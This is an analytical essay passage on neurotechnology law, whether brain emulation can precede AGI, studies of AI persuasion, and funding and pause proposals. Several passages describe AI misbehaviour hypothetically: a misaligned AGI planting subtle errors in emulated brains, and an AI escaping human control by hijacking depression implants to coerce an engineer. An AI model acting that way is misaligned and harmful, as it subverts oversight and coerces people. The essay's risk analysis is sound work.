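In October 2021, Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. Law 21.383 amended the constitution to require that legislation especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Chile's Supreme Court applied this protection in August 2023, when it ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had used one of its headsets.

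UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. They called on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, advised against non-medical use on children, and warned against employers using brain data to monitor productivity. The recommendation isn't binding, so a government that ignores it faces little more than criticism.

In 2024, Colorado's House Bill 24-1058 and California's Senate Bill 1223 added neural data to the sensitive information that the states' consumer privacy laws cover. Colorado's law applies only if a company uses the data, or intends to use it, to identify someone. California's excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information, such as a mood guessed from the way a person types. Both laws regulate businesses, not the police or the intelligence services. Because they cover only data, they don't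 protect people from a device that alters mood without recording anything. The MIND Act, a bill that three US senators introduced in September 2025, would have the Federal Trade Commission study how to fill gaps in the protection of neural data.

Caplan recommended almost the opposite emphasis, with individuals free to use new technologies and governments heavily scrutinized when they do. He reasoned that millions of people choosing for themselves will want different things, while a state may want everyone to conform. His approach would do little about accidental value shift, which comes from free choices, but it addresses the more permanent danger from states. Chile's constitution can restrain the state as well as companies, but a government might set its rules aside in a crisis, as Rafferty warns of legal protections generally.

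Rafferty suggests several other defences. Governments could stigmatise implants for healthy people, as treaties have stigmatised landmines. Hackers or an electromagnetic pulse might disable the devices a dictator relied on, though a pulse would also disable other nearby electronics. He also considers encouraging good consumer devices that only read the brain and need no surgery, so that fewer people might want implants that can change it. That could reduce the danger of forced stimulation, but it would give a ruling party a cheap and well-tested way to look for sceptics among its own officials.

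## What happens if AGI comes first, or both arrive together?

If AGI comes first and works as intended, it could help governments control dangerous brain technology. A device that changes people's moods or loyalties, by contrast, would do little to make AGI safe. But AGI would probably also lead to this brain technology within a few years, and the people who control the AGI might want to use the technology. AI can already change opinions through ordinary conversation, so some of the danger of manipulation would arrive with AGI or before it.

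### What a safe AGI could do, and for whom

Bostrom's argument for building superintelligence before other dangerous technologies applies well to brain manipulation. An AGI could check the software of every implant on sale for hidden functions, or search trial data for changes in empathy that the manufacturer never looked for. It could also help governments negotiate and enforce treaties. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes AI negotiators that share their governments' secrets with each other, agree on a deal and then forget everything else. AI inspectors could similarly search a rival's neuroscience laboratories and report only violations.

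Forethought's researchers expect technology that reshapes people's preferences to come late in a period of AI-driven progress, so they see limited value in preparing for it now. They still want at least a few people to become experts in it.

All this assumes that the AGI is safe and that its controllers mean well. Even dictators currently need supporters, who can desert them. A dictator whose army and civil service were run by obedient AI would need neither those supporters nor brain scans to find the disloyal ones. Forethought's researchers warn that if a small group seized power with an early AGI, nobody else could use a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it.

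The earlier example, in which a successful AGI cut the risk from brain technology from 5% to 1%, shows how much depends on the controllers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they are benign. If they aren't, suppose the AGI helps them manipulate people and the risk rises to 20%. The average is then

80% × 1% + 20% × 20% = 4.8%,

which is hardly better than 5%. These figures are invented, but a modest chance of bad controllers can cancel most of the protection.

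Ordinary users could cause trouble too. Forethought's paper describes a hypothetical religious believer who uses a brain-computer interface to make their faith much harder to change, and then does the same to their children. An AGI that simply did what people asked would help the believer do this.

### A century of neuroscience in ten years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used to build probes for studying small groups of neurons. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology, including neuroscience, into five to ten years. By powerful AI he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

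Amodei estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, and many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. He concludes that biology is short of ingenuity, which AI could supply.

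In neuroscience, he expects AI to help with drugs and genetics, tools that record and change the activity of individual neurons, theories of how networks of neurons compute, and psychotherapy and coaching. Together these might cure most mental illness and let people control everyday anger or anxiety. He is less sure about curing psychopathy, which might require reshaping an adult's brain. Tools that could give a psychopath a conscience could presumably also be used to weaken other people's consciences.

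Forethought's researchers reach a similar speed by adding up research effort. They calculate that effort would have to grow about 600-fold in ten years to produce a century of progress, because discoveries get harder to make and people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. To allow for slow experiments, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. In their conservative case, AI research effort still grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, which gives

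5¹⁰ ≈ 10 million-fold in ten years.

Forethought's paper is about technology as a whole. It lists drug development as an area that would speed up less, and argues that a century's worth of progress could happen even with no progress in medicine, so it only weakly supports a forecast about brains. Amodei's argument is more relevant, but it relies on a few examples of past discoveries, and he runs a company that sells AI.

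Human trials would slow progress, though perhaps not by much when a treatment works very well. Amodei points out that regulators approved COVID vaccines in nine months. He thinks much of the delay in clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work.

Side effects can take longer to detect than benefits. Researchers could quickly show that a device relieved most people's depression in a week, but if it also caused a slight loss of empathy after five years, they would need five years to find out. If AI cut the time between first use and wide adoption from the usual 30 years or so to three, millions of people could be using a device that nobody had worn for more than three years.

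Lawmakers would also struggle to keep up. Forethought's researchers compare a tenfold acceleration to technology moving at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Chile's Supreme Court first applied the country's constitutional protection for brain activity 22 months after it was adopted. At ten times the current pace, about 18 years' worth of new brain technology would arrive in that time.

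### From AGI to the first human emulation

Emulation would probably come later than better drugs and implants. Amodei considers it almost certainly possible in principle, but expects technical and social obstacles to delay it beyond his window of five to ten years. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder estimates how quickly a superintelligent AI could achieve it if money and permission were no problem. The work has three stages, which mostly have to be done in order.

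| Stage | Time | Main limit on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons compute and change | 3–12 months | Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature |
| Emulate a mouse and check the result | 2–4 months | Each failed attempt costs weeks or months |
| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2–4 months | Tissue takes time to prepare and image |

At best, the first stage takes three to six months and two batches of neurons, one to work out the rules and one to confirm them. That assumes computer simulations can replace most of the experiments. If they can't, the team needs three or four batches and up to a year.

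The team then scans a mouse brain, runs the emulation and compares its behaviour with that of real mice. If the scan missed an important protein, the team has to start again with another mouse. It should find such mistakes before it scans a human.

The stages total 7 to 20 months, close to djbinder's overall estimate of six months at best and more realistically over a year. A cautious team might also want to emulate a monkey first.

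Even the fast version requires a lot of equipment. Scanning a human brain in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes by djbinder's estimate, and manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable ones a year. An AGI could design the factories, but suppliers would still have to produce the lasers and cameras.

Djbinder also doubts that a superintelligence could find a way to scan a living brain instead. The scan would have to show details about 15 nanometres across, and the best MRI scans of brain activity only show details down to about 100,000 nanometres. Light microscopes show much finer detail than MRI, but only in the top millimetre of the brain.

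The 20 months don't include a long test of whether a copied person stays sane. Watching a copy live through ten years at five times human speed would add two years. Meanwhile, if AI research effort grew fivefold a year, as in Forethought's conservative case, it would grow about 15-fold in 20 months. By the time emulated researchers were ready to help make AGI safe, companies would probably have built far more capable AI systems without them.

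### Using a limited AGI to make emulations

Salamon suggests getting around this problem by building an AGI that people could only partly control and using it to develop emulations, which would then design a more sophisticated AGI. That first AGI would have to be good enough at neuroscience to do decades of work in months, yet too limited to take over.

Everyone else would also have to hold off on stronger AGI in the meantime. If a pause had a 5% chance of collapsing each month, it would have about a 70% chance of lasting seven months (0.95⁷), but only about a 36% chance of lasting 20 months (0.95²⁰). Salamon's plan therefore depends heavily on how smoothly the three stages go.

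*Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a proposal to grow a simulated brain from an embryo, includes a similar plan. Human-level AGI might finish the emulation during a short pause on superintelligence, though its author calls this a far shot. One reader objected that a general pause would also stop work on the specialised biological models the project needs. The author replied that the pause should cover only general-purpose language models above a certain level of ability. But the AGI doing the emulation work might well be one of those models. The rules would then have to let developers use the AGI they already had but forbid them to improve it, which inspectors might find hard to enforce.

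People would also be trusting copies made by an AGI they did not fully trust. A misaligned AGI could put small errors into the learning rules to make the copies easier to influence. Laboratories could catch some of these errors by comparing emulated neurons with living ones, but it is much less clear how anyone would check an AGI's ideas about alignment. Salamon's detour makes sense if people can check the AGI's neuroscience but not its alignment research. If they can check both, they could skip the emulations and have the AGI work on alignment directly.

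### If implants and AGI arrive together

Brain implants could become common at about the same time as AGI, though they may well come decades later. *Cause Area* estimates that neurotechnologies in clinical trials in 2022 could have large-scale effects in one to five decades, with a mean of 30 years, or about 2052. Counting 30 years from the 2004 test in a paralysed man would instead give 2034. *Cause Area* also lists greater risk from AI among the possible harms of neurotechnology. An AI might break into an implant that accepts software updates.

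One type of depression implant detects a harmful pattern of brain activity and interrupts it. An intruder could change the pattern that triggers the implant, so that it no longer responded to despair and interrupted other brain activity instead. The intruder could also switch the treatment off and demand a favour for switching it back on. Neither attack would give the user a new belief, but an AI trying to escape human control might need the help of only a few people, such as an engineer with access to a data centre.

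AI could also use brain readings to tell whether its arguments are persuading someone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) shows how this might work. The researchers trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9 on a 100-point scale, roughly matching a leading commercial model.

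Their system learned from opinions people reported in questionnaires. A headset could show, sentence by sentence, when a listener became doubtful or angry, and the AI could adjust before the listener said anything. It is uncertain whether this would help much, since the same selection method added only about 0.6 points on average for commercial models, and telling chatbots about the person they were talking to added about 0.4. Brain readings might be far more informative than a person's age and politics, but nobody has yet shown that they make AI more persuasive.

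An AGI could also improve brain stimulation. Human scientists could not tailor a device's software to each of millions of citizens, but millions of copies of an AGI might. The copies could continuously try a pattern of stimulation, measure the response and try a better one.

If a device can only read the brain, an intruder cannot use it to stimulate the brain directly, because the hardware has no circuit for delivering current. This limit has to be built into the hardware because an electrode that records can often stimulate as well, and a software setting is easy to change.

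But devices that only read the brain still carry risks. The AI can read the brain through the headset and influence it through a screen, which is enough for the persuasion system just described. It can threaten to reveal private reactions. It can also tamper with a device's output, for example by making an implant that turns attempted speech into text produce words the user never intended.

### How far conversation alone can go

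AI can already change people's opinions without brain data. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain rate a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with one of 19 AI models, and rate it again. Conversations averaged about nine minutes. When the researchers told the AI to be as persuasive as it could, opinions moved 8.3 points compared with a control group. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36–42% of the original change remained. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

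*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a second set of experiments, which matched AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. Most of the debaters then spent eight hours studying how the AI had argued, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

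The AI's main advantage was probably how much information it could produce. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words and made it wait around 90 seconds before each one, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which speakers were making things up.

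AI was also better at raising money. People who could keep or donate a £1 bonus gave about 15 pence more to Save the Children after talking to AI than after talking to professional fundraisers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the fact-heavy style that works best for changing opinions is less effective at producing political action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested action directly by telling models to get people to sign real petitions without revealing that aim.

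The effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months after the 2026 conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The participants were volunteers in paid surveys, and few voters would choose to spend 15 minutes arguing with a political chatbot. But many voters already talk to AI assistants every day, and nobody has measured the effect of years of such conversations.

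Persuasion can also do good. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory rated it roughly 10 to 14 points lower after discussing it with an AI. Of the several changes the researchers made to the conversations, only removing the facts clearly weakened the effect.

These results make it harder to treat AGI and brain manipulation as separate risks. Putting AGI first is supposed to delay manipulation until a superintelligence can help control it, but persuasive AI arrives before superintelligence, which weakens the case for AGI first. Persuasive AI also makes implants less important, because a government that supplied everyone's AI assistant could influence people all day without surgery. But an opinion that has moved two points after ten months is far from enforced loyalty. Implants would add most with people who refuse to listen, such as prisoners, who can ignore a chatbot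 but not an electrode.

### Before neuroscience speeds up

Some preparations, most clearly long-term studies, have to start early because AGI could not speed them up. Researchers could begin now by tracking how the values of people who use existing brain implants and mood-altering drugs change. By the time AI is producing new treatments every month, regulators would know which changes to look for and how soon they tend to appear.

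Manufacturers could build stimulation limits into the hardware, where no software update can remove them, and give every user a physical off switch. Lawmakers could ban companies from training persuasive AI on brain data. The neural privacy laws in Colorado and California were not written with this use in mind.

AI developers would have to decide which requests their models refuse. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked leading chatbots to argue for political positions, and the chatbots agreed in every conversation. There are good reasons to let AI argue about politics, but far fewer to let it design a device for punishing disloyal thoughts. Warnings can also give users some protection. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short general warning made people harder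 to persuade when an AI then tried to change their views.

Regulators will need capable AI to review a large number of new devices. Forethought's researchers point out that officials who work on sensitive matters often cannot use the best models. They suggest changing the rules and training staff now. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the surge has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning research. Governments could tie emergency rules for brain devices to the same sign.

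Limits on who controls AGI are more urgent than any rule about implants, because a safe AGI protects people from manipulation only if its controllers want it to. Rivals have the most reason to accept such limits while none of them knows who will have the strongest AGI. Once one side is clearly ahead, it has much less to gain from letting others inspect its laboratories.

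## Can anyone change the order?

Nothing anyone has tried so far would bring human emulation ahead of AGI. Doing so would mean speeding up brain technology or slowing down AGI. Existing efforts would move either date by days or months, but the gap is probably more than a decade. The order is easier to change for brain technologies that might arrive at about the same time as AGI, such as reliable lie detection.

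### How much money each field has

*Cause Area* estimated in 2022 that the world spent about $20 billion a year on neuroscience, give or take 25%. The largest funder it lists is the US National Institutes of Health, at $5–10 billion. The listed budgets add up to roughly half the total, so the rest is largely guesswork.

Its estimate of annual funding for neurotechnology other than drugs is about $4 billion, which could be wrong by half. Governments and charities supplied perhaps $2 billion of that, and companies supplied the rest. In the last quarter of 2021, investors announced about $850 million for companies in this field. A full year of investment at that rate, added to the $2 billion from governments and charities, would total $5.4 billion, so the $4 billion estimate was cautious for a year of strong investment.

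Newer deals suggest that private funding for brain technology has grown since then. Merge Labs raised $252 million in a single round, while Neuralink raised $363 million over its first six years. But funding for AI has grown far more.

| Field | Money |
|---|---|
| Brain emulation | A few tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Non-drug neurotechnology | About $4 billion a year (2022) |
| All neuroscience | About $20 billion a year (2022) |
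| AI research and development | $100–200 billion a year (2026) |
| Anthropic's share offering | $81 billion, once (2026) |

The AI research figure comes from djbinder's 2026 memo on emulation, and the last row comes from WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One AI company raised enough money in November to pay for all the world's non-drug neurotechnology for about 20 years.

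This imbalance is also the best argument for funding brain technology. A $100 million donation would barely increase AI funding, but it would give emulation researchers more than they now receive in three years. But such a small field cannot quickly put that much money to good use.

### What funders have tried

In 2022, *Cause Area* found only one prominent effort, Neuralink, with the stated aim of getting protective brain technology built first. Open Philanthropy had given about $6 million to the laboratory of Ed Boyden, who develops tools for studying the brain, but the money was apparently not meant to change what arrives first.

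The Foresight Institute is more explicit, describing a possible "re-ordering of technology arrival" in which emulation comes early enough to reduce the danger from unaligned AGI. Participants in its 2023 workshop, chaired by Anders Sandberg, discussed which approaches to emulation a coordinated effort could speed up and what risks this would create. Foresight has since started a grants programme. It says these efforts have found a range of promising projects, but admits that the field "remains nascent". This is a modest result, but a few years of small grants are unlikely to change the arrival date of a technology that is decades away.

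Large budgets don't guarantee results either. Europe committed about €1 billion to the Human Brain Project in 2013, and *Cause Area* reports that people in the field think it produced little of value.

Some cheaper measures might work better for ordinary neurotechnology. Patents give their owners much more control over brain devices than over AI algorithms, and large companies have sometimes bought smaller rivals' patents and shelved them. *Cause Area* suggests a patent pool, in which owners agree to license their inventions to one another, and says it would cost less than $100,000 to set up. Better handling of patents might, for example, have shortened the wait for transcranial magnetic stimulation, which treats depression with magnetic pulses. Researchers had reported effects on depression by 1994, but the FDA approved it only in 2008.

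A funder could also recruit a standing group of healthy volunteers willing to try new devices, so that each project doesn't have to find its own. It could spend tens of millions of dollars over about five years on one of the temporary research organisations that *Cause Area* says were ready to start in 2022.

Patents could also delay a dangerous device. A charity that owned a key patent could refuse to license it for loyalty tests. That might stop a company, but a dictatorship would probably copy the device anyway.

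### What $100 million would do for emulation

Djbinder tries to calculate whether emulation research is worth funding before AGI arrives. The model assumes that emulation will come after AGI, so the money can only shorten the wait between the two. It also assumes that emulations matter only if governments impose a moratorium on developing more capable AI, because otherwise AI would be far ahead by the time the first emulation was running.

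The first step is to estimate how much time the money would save. An AGI could quickly rediscover most of what human researchers had learned, so djbinder guesses that everything the field does before AGI would save only a few months afterwards. A donor gets credit for a share of those months.

| AGI arrives in | Other spending on emulation before then | Share from an extra $100 million | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by the $100 million |
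|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

The answer stays close to 0.3 months, or about nine days. If AGI comes later, the field has time to achieve more, but the donor accounts for a smaller share of it.

The next step is to ask whether nine days would matter. Suppose the moratorium has the same chance *h* of collapsing each month, emulation takes *T* months to build, and the money saves *Δ* months. The money makes a difference only if the moratorium collapses during the short interval between the earlier finishing date and the later one. The chance that it lasts about *T* months is e^(−hT), and the chance that it then collapses within an interval of *Δ* months is about hΔ. So the money raises the chance of finishing in time by about

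hΔ × e^(−hT).

If *h* is very small, the moratorium would have held anyway. If *h* is very large, it would have collapsed long before anyone finished. The gain is greatest when h = 1/T, which means that the moratorium lasts on average exactly as long as emulation takes to build. With *Δ* = 0.3 and *T* = 12, the greatest possible gain is

Δ/(eT) = 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%.

Djbinder reduces this to 0.3%, because the timing is unlikely to be so convenient. That cut may be slightly too large, since the formula gives at least 0.5% for any monthly chance of collapse between 5% and 20%, and drops to about 0.3% only when that chance is near 1% or 30%.

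The remaining numbers are guesses. Djbinder multiplies the 10% chance that copies of trusted people would be uniquely useful by a 10% chance that, if so, world politics would allow a moratorium. This gives a 1% chance of a world in which emulation matters. In that world, having emulations before the moratorium collapses might lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. The benefit of $100 million is then

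1% × 0.3% × 10 percentage points = 0.0003 percentage points,

or 0.003 points for each billion dollars. Djbinder concludes that this is probably not worth the money. A $10 million grant looks better, because it would save half as much time for a tenth of the price.

The conclusion depends heavily on the guesses. If copies of trusted people were 50% likely to be uniquely useful, instead of 10%, the estimated benefit would be five times as large. The $100 million would then be as good value as djbinder's $10 million grant, which is possibly worthwhile according to the memo. But the benefit would be 0.0015 points, a little less than the harm of roughly 0.002 points that the same money might do by bringing AGI closer.

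The model also leaves out a halt that begins before AGI, the case many supporters of emulation care about most. Human researchers would then have to do the work over decades. Both *T* and *Δ* would be much larger, but the greatest gain depends only on their ratio. If the first human emulation costs $20 billion and progress is proportional to spending, $100 million pays for 0.5% of the work. The greatest gain is then 0.5% ÷ 2.718, or about 0.2%, so an earlier halt doesn't make a single grant much more valuable. Funders would have to pay for a large part of the project to make a large difference.

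### What a six-week delay achieves

AI companies have begun to talk about slowing down. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading ones signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. The letter, reproduced in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone and that the tools for slowing everyone down together do not yet exist. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

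On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. WPXI reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Anthropic will use the time to improve security and alignment. He called this a substantial sacrifice, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

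The delay sets AGI back by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay and rival companies can keep training.

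Waiting periods would do more. A company that has built a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. AI now speeds up AI research a lot, so each wait would slow work on the next model, and the delays would add up. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants a law that starts with 60 to 90 days.

To compare these measures with what emulation needs, suppose that AGI would otherwise arrive in 2034 and the first human emulation 14 years later, in 2048, which is close to Schons's optimistic date.

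| Measure | Estimated delay | Share of a 14-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 0.05% |
| A 14-day wait for each new model | About 4 weeks | 0.5% |
| A 60–90-day wait for each new model | 3.5–5 months | 2–3% |
| A pause agreed by the US and China | About 2 years | 14% |

The waiting-period figures are for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, the closest of Lifland's milestones to AGI. They depend on companies keeping to the wait throughout a period of very rapid progress. Closing the gap would take about 2,000 delays like Anthropic's.

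Slowing AGI still looks far more effective than funding emulation. If a year of alignment research lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, the 3.5 to 5 months gained from the longer waiting period would lower it by about 0.3 to 0.4 points. That is roughly a thousand times the reduction djbinder expects from $100 million of emulation research. The comparison is very rough, but slowing AGI would help even if nobody ever emulated a brain.

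### Who could agree to a longer pause?

The last row of the table is the AI Futures Project's own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Semafor's *View* describes it, the United States and China would stop frontier research for a couple of years and check that nobody was cheating. Lifland argues that many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could not slow down for that long alone without losing its lead.

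In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The company he heads has chosen to slow down, but he still opposes the kind of halt that emulation would need.

Governments have been less willing than companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's call in September. President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The White House has since arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could help build trust, but it falls far short of an agreement to stop for 14 years.

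### Will somebody build it anyway?

One reason to doubt that anyone can change the order is Bostrom's 2002 premise that somebody will probably build any feasible and profitable technology. He was thinking mainly of technologies that need no rare materials or large factories, and of cases where a single violation of a ban could be fatal.

Nielsen finds this too dismissive of partial bans. He compares them to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He thinks public opposition has probably stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop. How profitable a technology is depends partly on what the public and governments will tolerate.

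The history of brain technology supports him. After the FDA halted sales of deep brain stimulators, about 20 years passed before a company ran the trials the agency wanted. A technology can also arrive late for no good reason. People flew paper hot-air lanterns before the year 200, but nobody went up in a hot-air balloon until 1783.

AGI may be easier to delay than Bostrom's argument suggests, because it currently depends on large factories. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. In 2018, the United States began pressing it to restrict sales to China. People in the industry have told Nielsen that ASML's lead is enormous and surprisingly hard to copy, and he guesses that a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. Emulation would need the same chips and thousands of microscopes, so governments could control it in a similar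 way. They would find it much harder to control a mood-altering drug or an ultrasound device that somebody could build at home.

This control weakens with time. Nielsen points out that small teams can often outdo a leading AI system within a few years of its release. A chip restriction might therefore last long enough for lie detection to arrive first, but it could fail long before anyone emulated a human brain.

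### Where two years would be enough

*Cause Area*'s estimate implies a range of 2032 to 2042 for the arrival of lie detection. Suppose that every date in that range is equally likely and that AGI arrives at the start of 2034. Lie detection then has a 20% chance of coming first. A two-year pause in AI would raise the chance to 40%, and so would research funding that brought lie detection forward by two years. Doing both would raise it to 60%.

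These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the order can still be changed for this kind of technology. A funder would then have to decide whether changing it is a good idea. Nielsen's main criticism of differential technological development is that people often cannot tell which technologies are protective.

Nielsen gives examples from outside brain science. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield was supposed to defend the United States, but critics thought it would make an American first strike more likely, because the country would have less to fear from retaliation. Bostrom has warned against developing forms of geoengineering that would let individuals change the climate on their own, while others see geoengineering as a defence against climate change. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk unless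 somebody designs it very carefully.

Opinions about AI have changed. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom named superintelligence as a technology especially worth promoting. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective. He wonders whether people worry most about whichever danger they are discussing at the time, which was nanotechnology in 2002 and is AI now. Nielsen himself now thinks that humanity may need superintelligence to develop other protective technologies.

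Nielsen thinks funders should still try to judge whether a technology is protective. He recommends that they ask several independent groups, and ask again regularly as the technology develops. He also suggests studying which past inventions turned out to be safer or more dangerous than people expected. For lie detection, a funder could pay for the research in stages and stop if the device began to work better on frightened prisoners than on trained diplomats. But by then the results might already be public, and a police force could continue the work without the funder.
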